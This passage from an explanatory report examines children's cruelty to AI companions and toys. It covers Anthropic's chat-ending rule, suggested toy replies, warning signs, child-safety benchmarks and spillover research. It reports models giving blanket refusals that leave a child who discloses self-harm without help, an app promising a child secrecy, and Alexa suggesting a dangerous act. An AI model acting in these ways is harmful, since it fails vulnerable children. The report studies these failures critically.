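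Anthropic has since added a rule against abusive behaviour towards its models, which it announced in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) and which took effect on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rule forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", but only in extreme cases where the cruelty has "no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing are exempt. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) says that Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending the chat, and that the rule doesn't mention banning anyone. However, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to suspend people who break its rules in general. Goa notes that Anthropic hasn't published how often Claude ends a chat.

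Much of what children do to machines would probably not break this rule. A 10-year-old who insults a chatbot to see how it reacts has a purpose anyone can recognise. A teenager who spends weeks driving a character to despair for fun comes closer to breaking it, although that could pass for dark fiction.

Children are not the intended users of the chat-ending feature. When Anthropic introduced it, only adults were allowed to use Claude.ai. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude can end chats on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, a programming tool. Toymakers can build on the same models, and Anthropic has separate guidelines for products that serve minors, but a toy wouldn't necessarily be able to end a chat. A child would most likely come across the feature while using a parent's account.

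That child could learn the useful lesson that others don't have to stay and listen to cruelty. They could also conclude that Claude left because it was hurt, especially if somebody tells them why the feature exists. Anthropic's precaution is reasonable for adults who can tell "might conceivably have welfare" from "is upset", but a 7-year-old mostly can't. A toymaker can give a true reason for the same action without mentioning welfare, by having the toy say "I stop when the game is about hurting."

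The child might also learn that making Claude leave is an achievement. Joon cheered when a toy couldn't do his sum, and a group of friends could easily compete to see who can make a chatbot quit fastest. If they can open a new chat at once, none of them loses anything by playing.

Some children will take it much more seriously than the maker intended when a companion ends a conversation. In Andries and Robertson's *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), some children worried that a smart speaker might one day punish people who had been rude to it. A companion that goes silent after an insult could feed that fear. It should say when the child can start it again, and the maker should make sure earlier insults have no delayed effects. Andries and Robertson ask designers to choose replies to rudeness that suit children. Whether those replies should also teach politeness is a separate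 question.

### From teasing to a threat

Suppose Mia, who is 7, is playing a space game alone with a plush rocket that runs on a language model. She teases the rocket, then starts threatening it. The replies suggested here draw on the experiments, but no one has tested them together.

Mia begins with "You're a baby. You can't even count." The rocket can tease her back by saying, "I can count to a million, but you'd fall asleep. Which planet next?" If she is already cross because the rocket keeps mishearing her, the joke may annoy her further. Setting a limit now would be riskier, because she would learn that "baby" makes the rocket turn serious and would have a good reason to say it again.

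Next Mia says, "You're ugly and nobody likes you." A cheerful "You're so funny!" would suggest that the rocket hadn't understood, or that the insult was acceptable. "That hurts my feelings" would probably be false, and might be the reaction she wanted. The rocket could say, "That's a mean one. It would really upset a kid at school. Shall we land on Saturn or Mars?" This reply could sound like a teacher's, and it confirms which words hurt people. Changing the subject so quickly could also be a mistake if she is repeating what another child said to her.

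Saturn doesn't interest her. "Cry!" she says. "Cry or I'll pull your fin off." She has backed an order with a threat, so sobbing would show her that threats work. Some sobbing would be fine if she had invented a game about a crying rocket. The rocket can answer, "I can't cry. If you pull my fin off, it'll stay off until somebody sews it back on." She may pull the fin to check, and the rocket can't stop her. It shouldn't claim that losing a fin would break its voice, because she could disprove that in seconds and would then have less reason to believe the rocket about water.

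At bath time, Mia tells the rocket, "I'm going to drown you." The rocket says, "Water would break my speaker. I'm made not to play drowning games. We can go to Saturn or stop for a bit." If she says "drown" again, the rocket has to stop playing. If it suggests Jupiter instead, she will know that it was never likely to stop. The software could also have misheard "I'm going to crown you", in which case the rocket would have refused a harmless game. Asking Mia to repeat herself would clear that up, but it would also invite her to make the threat again.

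Mia chants, "Drown, drown, drown! I'm going to kill you!" The toy rocket says calmly, "I'm stopping now. You can press my button in a minute and we'll play something else," and then stops. The minute is a guess, because nobody has worked out how long a talking toy should pause. Mia may have wanted the rocket to be quiet, in which case she has learned that a threat will quiet it. If she presses the button straight away, the rocket has to stay off for the full minute, as it said it would. If she sounds frightened or desperate instead of gleeful, a pause could be the wrong reply, and she may need an adult.

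A minute later she presses the button. The rocket says, "Hi, Mia. Saturn or Mars?" It doesn't ask for an apology, because that would suggest it had been sulking. It doesn't mention the threats either, which could make them seem unimportant, though she has just sat through a minute of silence because of them. If she brings up the bath again right away, the rocket should stop sooner, using the same words as before, since a new reply each time would give her a reason to keep going.

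## When does cruelty or a threat mean that the child needs help?

A threat against a toy usually comes from curiosity, a game or a bad mood. It is more worrying when the child keeps replaying the same grim scene, seems upset by it, names a real person or describes a plan. Companion AIs are poor at noticing these signs, and an alarm that reacted to violent words alone would nearly always be wrong. When a child needs help, telling a parent is usually right, but it can be dangerous if that parent is hurting the child.

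### Aggressive play and its warning signs

Young children's games are full of killing, monsters and people falling off cliffs. Pretending lets a child control something frightening and stop it at will. The players usually laugh, swap roles or bring the dead back to life, which shows that they don't mean it. A rocket that drowns in the game is normally back in space the next day, because the game can't continue without it.

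Very violent play can still accompany other difficulties. In 2001 the psychologists Judy Dunn and Claire Hughes published a study of 80 preschoolers playing with a friend. Half of the preschoolers had parents who found them hard to manage. Children who invented more violent fantasies tended to get angrier with their friend, and showed less empathy in moral judgements two years later. This is a tendency across the group, and many children who love sword fights are kind.

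Play that repeats a real event tends to look different from other play. In 1976, kidnappers took children from a school bus in Chowchilla, California, and buried them in a truck trailer. The psychiatrist Lenore Terr studied the children afterward. Some of them re-enacted parts of the ordeal again and again with little variation, and playing didn't relieve their fear.

The psychologist Dewey Cornell's guidelines for American schools distinguish transient threats, which a child makes in anger or as a joke and soon drops, from substantive threats, which reflect a lasting intention to hurt someone. A specific victim and a plan are reasons to take a threat seriously.

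Applied to a child with a talking rocket, the signs might look like this:

| Sign | Probably play | Reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Rigidity | The rocket drowns, then turns into a shark | The rocket drowns the same way every night, and the child won't allow another ending |
| Distress | The child is giggling or showing off | The child is crying or frightened and can't seem to stop |
| Real people | "The pirate king will drown you!" | "I'm holding you under like my uncle does to me" |
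| Plans | "I'll throw you in a volcano" | "I'm taking the kitchen scissors to school for Ben tomorrow" |

None of these signs proves that a child needs help. Many 4-year-olds demand the same game for weeks, and a girl may name her brother only because he has just annoyed her. An adult who knows the child can ask what has changed lately, but a toy may have no record that she has a brother.

### How much violence children type to chatbots

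Violent chat is common, and more so among younger children. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app with a keyboard that records what a child types. The researchers counted in app-days, where one app-day is everything one child typed into one app on one day. Violence appeared in 15% of the 42,355 app-days, and 21% of the children had at least one such day. For under-12s the share was between 15% and 24%, depending on age, compared with 6–8% at ages 16 and 17. Children also typed more words on app-days with violence than on any other kind.

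These figures are a poor guide to how many children were in danger. A day counted as violent if the child described killing, punching or even slapping, including in a story. One example, which the researchers invented to resemble real messages, is "He came at me with rage and I blocked his punch". The category doesn't separate an adventure story from a threat against the chatbot or a plan to hurt a classmate. The keyboard also didn't record the chatbots' replies, so some children may have been responding to violence that the chatbot introduced. The researchers did see a lot of explicit role-play that combined sex and violence, which is a concern when the child is 11, even if nobody is about to get hurt.

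Aura (2025) had earlier published more alarming numbers from what appears to be the same data, reporting violence in 37% of children's companionship chats and in 44% of those at age 11. But companionship made up only 42% of the children's AI use, and 37% of 42% is about 16% of all use, so the two analyses roughly agree. Aura sells monitoring to worried parents, and it chose the denominator that gave the higher percentage. The later study was peer reviewed, but it isn't an independent check, because it used Aura's data and people from the company helped to write it.

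The sample could make this material look rarer or more common than it is. Maheux and colleagues suspect that children without monitoring type even more of it, but some parents may have bought the app because their child was already in trouble. Only 98 of the participants were under 10, and eight of those were supposedly aged 1, so the study is of little use for understanding the age group that plays with talking toys.

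### Can a companion tell that something is wrong?

Talking toys miss much of what young children feel. Researchers at the University of Cambridge ran the first systematic study of how such toys might affect children up to age 5. After each filmed play session, they interviewed the child and a parent, using drawing to help the child talk. The toy, Gabbo, told a sad three-year-old that it was "a happy little bot". It also sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and failed to respond to some apparently important remarks about feelings.

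The toy was also bad at pretending. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present", and changed the subject. A toy that can't follow an imaginary present is unlikely to distinguish a pretend drowning from a real one. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that a child may confide in the toy instead of a grown-up and get comfort from neither. The study covered only one toy and 14 children, so it can't show how often that happens.

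Nomisha Kurian, also at Cambridge, calls the wider problem an "empathy gap". A chatbot can sound caring without grasping what a child feels or needs, and University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'* reports that children are likely to miss this. The Sector's *New study proposes child safe framework for AI* says Kurian examined cases where children, or adult researchers posing as children, had problems with AI. OECD's *AI Chatbots' Empathy Gap Poses Risks to Children* (2024) recounts the best-known case, in which Amazon's Alexa told a child to touch a live plug with a coin. That happened before ChatGPT existed, and it shows a failure to recognise danger more than a failure of empathy. Collected cases can't show how common such failures are.

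*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 language models on 500 questions that a 7- to 11-year-old might ask, including some about bullying and self-harm. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. When nothing in the question suggested a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When the instructions said that the user was aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. A toymaker can get this improvement by adding one sentence about the user's age to the toy's instructions, but a child using a parent's chatbot account doesn't benefit.

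In five-question conversations with a simulated child, many models' answers got worse as the questions continued, mostly because the models fell back on generic refusals and offered less emotional support. A child who keeps testing a companion could therefore get the least help when they reveal something serious.

A refusal can look safe in a test and still give a child no help. Arif and colleagues found that when models had no sign that the user was a child, 84% of their answers about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 risky prompts, some in the voice of a vulnerable child and others in the voice of somebody trying to exploit one. Failure rates ran from 2% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 did much better than its predecessor. But a program that answered every prompt with "Sorry,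 I cannot help with that request" would have passed 99.9% of the time. Although that reply is fine for a predator, it doesn't help a child who has just admitted wanting to die.

Finished products do badly too. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, from KORA, a project that measures AI's safety for children, describes a test of 11 popular apps. One AI posed as a child or teenager, and another graded the 1,144 conversations and failed 47% of them. Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that had been disconnected since 2023. KORA admits that it can't be sure real children talk like its simulated ones. The conversations were also too short to show patterns that build up over weeks, such as rigid, repeated play.

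### The missing test

None of these tests has a category for a child being cruel to the AI. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' 12 risk areas don't include it, nor does KORA's published list of risks. Arif and colleagues have a category for aggression and bullying, but none for hostility towards the model. The closest entry is in the risk classification *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025), which includes an AI failing to detect or redirect bullying or violence by a young user.

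KORA's list treats claiming to have feelings and using guilt to keep a child engaged as risks, so a toy that begged for its life could lose marks. But the simulated child would have to threaten the toy first, and no scenario on the list calls for that.

A good test would use the same threat in different circumstances. "I'm going to drown you" could come during a pirate game, after a string of misheard commands, or right after "that's what Mum did to me". The companion should lose marks for missing the last case or for treating the pirate game as an emergency. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues measured only the first kind of mistake, because the right response to every one of their prompts was to decline or redirect.

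### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company builds an alarm that catches 90% of the children who need help, and wrongly flags only 5% of those who don't. That sounds accurate, but the result depends on how rare real trouble is. If *p* is the share of chats with a real problem, *s* the share of those that the alarm catches, and *f* the share of harmless chats that it flags by mistake, then:

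share of alerts that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Nobody knows the true value of *p* for children who threaten their toys. Here is what would happen in 10,000 such chats at two invented rates, with *s* at 90% throughout:

| Chats with a real problem | Harmless chats flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
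| 1 in 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

In the third row, a parent who gets an alert has about a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong. A child who threatens a toy once a day would set off roughly 18 false alerts a year, and few parents would still be reading them carefully by the end of the year. The alerts would also miss one of the ten children in trouble.

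An alarm triggered only by violent wording would do worse. In the data from Maheux and colleagues, it would have gone off on 6,460 app-days. If one app-day in 1,000 had involved a child in real danger, there would have been about 42 such days. Even if the alarm had caught all of them, fewer than 1% of its alerts would have been correct.

Software also misses danger when the words don't sound dangerous. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) found that Llama Guard, a family of models built to screen messages for safety, struggled to recognise unsafe requests related to education. A child might also say "this is what happens when you cry" while holding a toy under the tap, without using a violent word.

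A second check that threw out nine in ten of the 500 false alerts and kept eight of the nine correct ones would raise the share of correct alerts from 2% to about 14%. The companion could do some of this checking itself by asking, "Is that part of our game, or did it really happen?" But on Alexa, asking people why they had said something offensive nearly always led to more of it, so it is best to ask only when the chat already contains another sign, such as a real person's name. A frightened child may also answer that it was only a game, even if it really happened.

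### Whom should the companion tell?

For a small child, the obvious person to turn to is a parent. A 5-year-old can't arrange help alone, and a parent may immediately recognize the drowning game from last night's film. But parents tend to know less than they think about what their children do with AI. The University of Cambridge's article on the empathy gap cites a survey in which half of students aged 12 to 18 had used ChatGPT for school, but only 26% of parents knew.

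The simplest way to involve a parent is to keep the toy within earshot, which requires no alarm. The Cambridge researchers recommend keeping AI toys in shared family rooms, where an adult can overhear a threat and also hear whether the child is giggling or crying. This works far better for toys than for phones, and only if someone has time to listen.

Older children have a stronger claim to privacy. A 14-year-old who writes "I could kill my sister" may be calming down by writing it, and an alert could start an argument and teach them to write it somewhere else. Some children also tell a chatbot what they find hardest to say at home, and they may tell nobody if they expect it to report everything. Thorn's *As AI Becomes Part of Kids’ Response to Online Harm* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17, those who had experienced an online sexual interaction were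 twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as those who had been bullied online.

A companion should never promise to keep a child's secrets, because it may one day have to break the promise, and because people who abuse children ask for secrecy too. One app in KORA's test made this promise to a lonely simulated 10-year-old, saying, "Secret's safe with me." A companion can instead explain early on, in words the child understands, what it would pass on and to whom. A teenager might reasonably accept that it would pass on a plan to hurt someone but not an angry remark.

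Responding is harder when a parent is causing the harm. Suppose a boy pushes his bear under the tap and says, "Dad does this when I cry." The father probably set up the app, so an alert would go to his phone and he would learn that his son has been talking about it. The boy could then be punished and learn that telling someone makes things worse.

Language models currently handle this badly. Arif and colleagues looked at a small sample of 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. In 16, the model referred the child to a parent or family member without any qualification, and only 20 clearly recommended an adult outside the situation. The fault looks fixable, because when the researchers trained their own model on better answers, all 16 of its replies in a similar comparison named a safe alternative, such as a teacher or school nurse, while the model they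 started from never did.

The bear could say, "That isn't OK, and it isn't your fault. Is there a grown-up at school you feel safe with? You could tell them what you told me." If the boy was making it up, this does little harm, whereas a mistaken alert could lead to an investigation. It also sends nothing to his father's phone. But it depends on the boy acting on it, and a 4-year-old who is at home all day may have no teacher to tell.

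Someone outside the family would have to see that child's conversation and be able to act. KORA found that eight of the 11 apps gave children no real way to report abuse to an authority that could act on it. A company could employ trained people to read the most serious alerts and contact child protection services, but at the rates in the third row of the table, they would read more than 500 private conversations to find nine children in trouble.

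## Does mistreating machines change how children treat people?

Nobody knows, because there seems to be no published study that followed children who abuse robots or chatbots to see how they treated people later. Indirect evidence suggests that the way people treat machines may affect how they treat each other, but probably only slightly. Children pick up words and habits from talking machines and try some of them on their parents, and adults can be slightly harsher with each other right after using an AI. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and notes that most of it captures only short-term effects. It leaves how age matters to future work.

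### From Kant's dog to the talking toy

Long before robots existed, people worried that cruelty to animals could lead to cruelty to people. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals, but he still condemned cruelty to them. In his lectures on ethics, he said that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to earn its keep does not wrong the dog, but damages a kindness in himself that he owes to other people. Kant also pointed to William Hogarth's engravings of the stages of cruelty, in which a boy who torments animals grows up to be a murderer.

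This argument applies easily to robots because it holds even if the victim doesn't matter morally. In 2008 Blay Whitby, who writes on the ethics of AI, urged designers to discuss the abuse of human-like machines before such machines became common. In 2012 Kate Darling went further and proposed legal protection for social robots, partly on Kant's grounds. She observed that a parent who stops a toddler from kicking a robot pet may be protecting an expensive toy, but may also worry that the child will kick a cat next.

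The argument that mistreating machines leads to mistreating people rests on two claims, both of which critics doubt. The first is that tormenting a lifelike machine is much like tormenting a living thing, and the second is that doing it often weakens the feelings that normally hold a person back.

One reply is that children understand pretend violence as pretend. A boy who shoots his friend with a finger knows that his friend isn't hurt, so he isn't practising real violence. Whether this applies to a talking toy depends on whether the child believes the toy has feelings. A 14-year-old who thinks a chatbot is just a program has no sympathy to suppress while insulting it. But most of the children in the closet experiment thought that Robovie had feelings, and a 6-year-old who keeps hurting a toy he believes is in pain is ignoring what looks like suffering. So Kant's argument is most plausible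 for young children and for machines that act hurt. If the argument is right, making a toy cry to discourage cruelty may get some children used to ignoring crying.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio objected in 2018 that animals can suffer and today's robots can't, so we can't assume that hitting a robot affects a person in the same way as hurting an animal. Calling it "cruelty" can also prejudge the question. Beating a carpet doesn't make someone crueller, so the argument has to show that hitting a robot is more like beating a dog than beating a carpet. Darling herself has said that we don't know whether violence towards robots is a harmless outlet or a kind of training.

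The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot can show a vice in the person even if it has no further consequences, so his argument doesn't depend on evidence about later behaviour. This may be a fair judgement of an adult who regularly makes a chatbot beg, but a 5-year-old who threatens a toy to find out whether it minds is mostly showing curiosity.

### What children pick up from a talking machine

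*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment with children. It tested whether a child who learned a way of speaking from a machine would use it with a person, and it did not involve cruelty. In a laboratory, 22 children aged 5 to 10 chatted with an animated character on a tablet, which a hidden operator controlled. The character told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. All the children learned to do this, most of them at the first opportunity.

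Each child then talked to a second character, to a parent, and to a researcher they hadn't met. All three slowed their speech at some point, and none of them mentioned the word. The parents tried slowing down again at home, usually within a day.

| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
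| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Because "bungo" is a nonsense word, there is no doubt where the children learned it. That is an advantage over studying rudeness, which a child can pick up anywhere.

But the children didn't treat their parents like machines. They said "bungo" to the characters matter-of-factly, while 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully or affectionately. One girl grinned and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying the word. Several parents said the word had become a private joke. With the researcher, most of the children waited politely for her to finish her very slow question, though some were visibly trying not to laugh.

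The experiment made it easy for children to carry the word over to their parents. The parents were imitating the machine's odd behaviour, which practically invited the children to respond as they had to the machine. The word was also useful and harmless, and a child has good reason to expect a parent to react differently to "bungo" than to "you're stupid and nobody likes you". The results therefore show that children can carry a habit from a machine to a person, and that they consider who the person is before using it. Hiniker and colleagues studied one word in one session, and according to GeekWire, Hiniker cautioned that assistants such as Siri and Alexa might still influence children's habits in subtler ways.

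A longer study of families found behavior closer to rudeness. In *He Is Just Like Me*, Garg and Sengupta (2020) collected 38,465 commands that 18 families gave their Google Home smart speakers over an average of 58 weeks, and interviewed the parents and children. When the speaker failed to understand, older children often told it things like "you are a really stupid machine." Children also learned to raise their voices to make it understand them.

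Parents in two of the families said that their children had started using this loud, aggressive tone with other people. One mother said that her son now shouts if she doesn't listen to him: "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too." If she is right, the boy was repeating something that had worked on the speaker. He could have learned to do this without enjoying being unkind to it or thinking that it had feelings. In that case, giving the speaker a better microphone might improve his manners more than having it lecture him.

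She may be wrong, since children also shout at parents who ignore them in homes without a smart speaker. Garg and Sengupta had no such homes to compare, and they studied how families used the device without following up children who abused it. Mascheroni's *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?* has the same limits. It draws on interviews over time with 20 families about how they adopted and made sense of smart speakers. Broader warnings go well beyond this evidence. Medical Xpress' *Voice-control smart devices might hinder kids' social and emotional development, says expert* (2022) reports Cambridge researcher Anmol Arora's view that voice assistants might impede children's empathy and compassion, but this was an opinion published in a medical journal, not an experimental finding.

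### Does it help to make children say "please"?

Companies responded to parents' complaints about rudeness by adding politeness features. In 2018 Amazon introduced Magic Word, which has Alexa thank children for saying "please", and Google introduced a similar feature called Pretty Please. Both reward polite requests but still carry out rude ones without comment.

There is little evidence on how these features affect the way children speak to people. The nearest experiments involve adults. In 2018 Michael Bonfert and colleagues tested a voice assistant that refused impolite requests with 20 participants. Participants started saying "please" more often to get what they wanted, but many said afterwards that a machine had no right to demand it. The researchers didn't measure whether participants became more polite to other people.

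In 2019, Nathan Burton and James Gaskin studied 274 people of college age and found no sign that the way participants treated their digital assistants affected how they treated other people. This is mildly reassuring, but the participants had largely settled their manners before they owned a digital assistant, so the finding may not hold for a 4-year-old who is still learning them.

Garg and Sengupta think that Pretty Please, which compliments children for saying "please", is too limited because a child can say the word in an angry or sarcastic tone. A child could even be complimented for saying "please cry, or I'll pull your fin off". The reward teaches children to say "please", which most of them can already do. They find it harder to notice when somebody has had enough, and they can't practice that on a smart speaker because it never reaches that point.

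Hiniker and colleagues suggest a more promising use of the same technology. A machine could teach children a simple routine for arguments, such as pausing before answering, and parents could then build on it as they did with "bungo". The children in their experiment enjoyed sharing the word with a parent, so the parent's role may matter as much as the machine's. No one has yet tried this with a routine for handling anger.

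### Relief or practice?

Guingrich and Graziano, in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguish two effects that mistreating an AI could have. With "relief", someone who shouts at a chatbot releases their anger and is then gentler with people. With "practice", they get used to shouting and do it to people as well. Which effect occurs matters a good deal for design, because if relief were common, parents might reasonably give an angry child a robot to yell at.

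Some designers have taken that idea seriously. Michal Luria has proposed "cathartic objects", including a cushion that shakes harder as someone sticks more sharp tools into it. Guingrich and Graziano are sceptical, because research has generally found that venting anger doesn't work. In a 2002 experiment, Brad Bushman had angry students hit a punchbag. Those who thought about the person who had annoyed them ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who sat quietly.

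That is a good reason not to recommend tormenting a toy as therapy. It is weaker evidence for practice, since the students were furious with a particular person and many children who threaten toys aren't angry with anyone. Guingrich and Graziano also overstate the research on children by listing the "bungo" experiment among studies in which aggressive talk to an assistant led to more aggression towards people. The experiment didn't measure aggressive talk or aggression towards people, and most of the children who used the word with a parent did so warmly.

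Guingrich and Graziano theorize that carry-over depends on seeing the AI as having a mind like a person's, because the user then draws on the same mental habits for both. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested part of this theory. For 21 days, 183 adults spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their relationships or social health. Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with friends and family.

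This result fits the theory but can't confirm it. The researchers didn't vary how human the chatbot seemed, and people who take a chatbot seriously may be more willing to say that it changed their lives. The effects they reported could also be good, and the experiment didn't involve cruelty. But if the theory is correct, a companion that is honest about probably not having feelings should cause less spillover than one that claims to be hurt.

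Another experiment did have adults mistreat an AI and then deal with a person. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, asked American supervisors to work with ChatGPT on a statement for a company whose toy had prompted health complaints, and then on an ethical dilemma. They randomly assigned participants to praise ChatGPT, get angry with it, try to shame it by blaming it, or stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to an imaginary employee who had forgotten an important safety check.

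People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile and disappointed emails than people who had praised it. This could equally be spillover from blame or from praise, because Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between the blaming group and the neutral one. The angry group didn't differ significantly from the others either, which doesn't fit well with the idea that any hostility towards AI carries over. Participants also received Jamie's email within minutes of criticising somebody's work as instructed, so they may just have stayed in the same frame of mind.

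Even polite conversations with an AI can have some effect. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024), Tey and colleagues had people do a creative task with GPT-4, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI then judged a stranger's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 59% of the AI group were harsher than the average member of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Gu and colleagues add that the AI group had used more demanding language, which might have carried over into their judgments.

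A larger experiment by Harrell and Traeger used economic games with 4,171 participants. People who had played against bots that cheated them cooperated less with human partners afterwards. Because the bots mistreated the people, the result is a better guide to how a nasty companion might affect a child than to what a child might learn from mistreating one.

All these participants were adults, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted until the next day. Children might be more impressionable, but they also have classmates and siblings who object when somebody is unkind, and those objections teach them not to mistreat people.

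### What the video-game research suggests

Researchers have much better data on the same basic question from violent video games, because they have followed thousands of children who play them. In a game, as with a chatbot, a child does something cruel to a character that can't really suffer. Researchers have argued about the results for decades, although the two sides' estimates differ less than their conclusions do.

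In 2010, Craig Anderson and colleagues, who think violent games increase aggression, published a large meta-analysis, which is a study that combines the results of many others. Christopher Ferguson, the best-known sceptic, published his own in 2015. Two later analyses used only studies that followed young people over time. The one by Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) supports Anderson's side, and the one by Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) supports the sceptics. The table shows the strength of the link between violent games and aggression on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

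| Meta-analysis | What it combined | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Experiments and surveys with about 130,000 people | 0.19 |
| Ferguson | 101 studies of children and teenagers | 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues | 24 studies that followed over 17,000 young people | 0.11, or 0.08 with more controls |
| Drummond and colleagues | 28 studies that followed about 21,000 young people | 0.06 |

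Suppose we take the half of all children who play the most violent games. If the games made no difference, 50% of them would be more aggressive than the typical child. With a link of 0.19 the figure would be about 56%, and with 0.06 it would be about 52%. (This assumes that both gaming and aggression follow a bell curve.)

Anderson's side argues that even a small effect matters when millions of children play. The sceptics reply that a link of 0.06 is so weak that flaws in the studies could have produced it. Parents who let a 9-year-old play very violent games may differ from other parents in many ways, and no study can allow for all of them. A 2017 reanalysis by Hilgard and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured experiments with positive results, which would make Anderson's figure too high. Much of the "aggression" is also mild, and in many experiments it means giving another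 player a burst of unpleasant noise.

Tormenting a companion could have a larger effect than playing violent video games, because the companion responds to the child's own words, uses their name and may have been a friend for months, while the enemies in a shooting game are anonymous and designed as targets. The effect could also be smaller, because children spend hours a week on games that reward violence with points, and few would spend that long threatening a companion.

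If the effect were about as strong as the games' effect, small studies would miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a link of strength *r*, researchers need roughly 7.85 / *r*² children. They would need about 220 children for a link of 0.19 and about 2,200 for one of 0.06, compared with the 22 in the "bungo" experiment.

### What cruelty to animals suggests

Criminologists have a modern version of Kant's own example, called the graduation hypothesis, which holds that people start by hurting animals and move on to hurting people. It became popular through studies of violent prisoners, many of whom remembered tormenting animals as boys. But because these studies begin with people who became violent, they leave out those who hurt animals as children and did not become violent adults.

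Arnold Arluke and colleagues used a better method in 1999, comparing the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted for animal cruelty in Massachusetts with those of 153 neighbours. The animal abusers were much more likely to have committed a violent crime (37% compared with 7%), and were also more likely to have committed theft, drug and public disorder offences. Their cruelty to animals was no more likely to come before the violence than after it.

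Neither finding fits the idea that hurting animals trained these people to hurt humans. The animal cruelty should have come first, and it is hard to see how it would have taught anyone to steal a car. A 2013 meta-analysis by Glenn Walters likewise found that animal cruelty is about as strongly associated with non-violent crime as with violent crime. A more natural explanation is that animal cruelty and crime share the same causes. Children who see violence at home, for instance, are more likely to hurt animals and to get into fights.

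This means that a link between abusing machines and abusing people would prove very little about whether one leads to the other. The 2018 paper on verbal disinhibition towards robots reports in its title that such behaviour goes along with general antisociality, but that could be because rude people are rude to everything. Cruelty to animals may well make some children worse, and it is wrong in any case because the animal suffers.

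The distinction matters in practice. If a child is rough with a toy because somebody is rough with him, a toy that gets him to stop removes a sign of the problem without solving it.

The case that mistreatment carries over to people is also weaker for machines than for animals. A child who insults a chatbot sees only text, whereas one who goes on hurting a cat has to ignore its struggling and cries of real pain, and risks a scratch.

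### How the abuse looks to other people

Abusing a robot can look terrible even if it does no harm. In 2020, Christoph Bartneck and Merel Keijsers showed viewers 16 video clips in which people did the same violent things to a human or to a robot. Viewers found the abuse of the robot no more acceptable than the abuse of the human. But when the victims fought back, viewers judged the robots more harshly than the humans, which is another difficulty for companions that get angry.

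The abuse bothers onlookers partly because of what it seems to suggest about the abuser. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 online participants, some of them American, one of three videos of people attacking a robot.

In one video, a person pulled the legs off a spider-like robot. In the others, people laughed as they kicked and pushed a robot that walked on two legs or had a fully human shape. Viewers of the spider were mostly detached, and one wondered how many legs it could lose and still move. Viewers of the other robots were angrier, and many condemned the people in the videos. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"

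The robots' shape may not be the only reason for the difference, because nobody was laughing at the spider. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* reports a similar pattern, but it appears to describe the same 201 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. They document a belief that people who mistreat robots will mistreat people. The belief is widespread and could be true, but the viewers knew no more than anyone else about whether it is.

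Adults may make the same inference about a child. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* reports an experiment on home devices in which 61% of participants considered spoken aggression alone to be mistreatment, and 85% did when the aggression was also physical. A parent who overhears "I'm going to drown you" may reasonably dislike how it sounds. But a parent who concludes that the child is turning into a bully is predicting an effect that nobody has measured.

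### Companions that forgive everything and companions that beg

Even if being cruel to a companion doesn't change how a child treats people, the companion's replies might. If a girl says something vicious to a friend, the friend might cry or tell a teacher, and the two usually have to make up before they can play again. She can skip all of that with a toy that answers every threat cheerfully or even apologises. Gu and colleagues suspect that AI systems encourage curt, one-sided habits partly because users never have to make amends.

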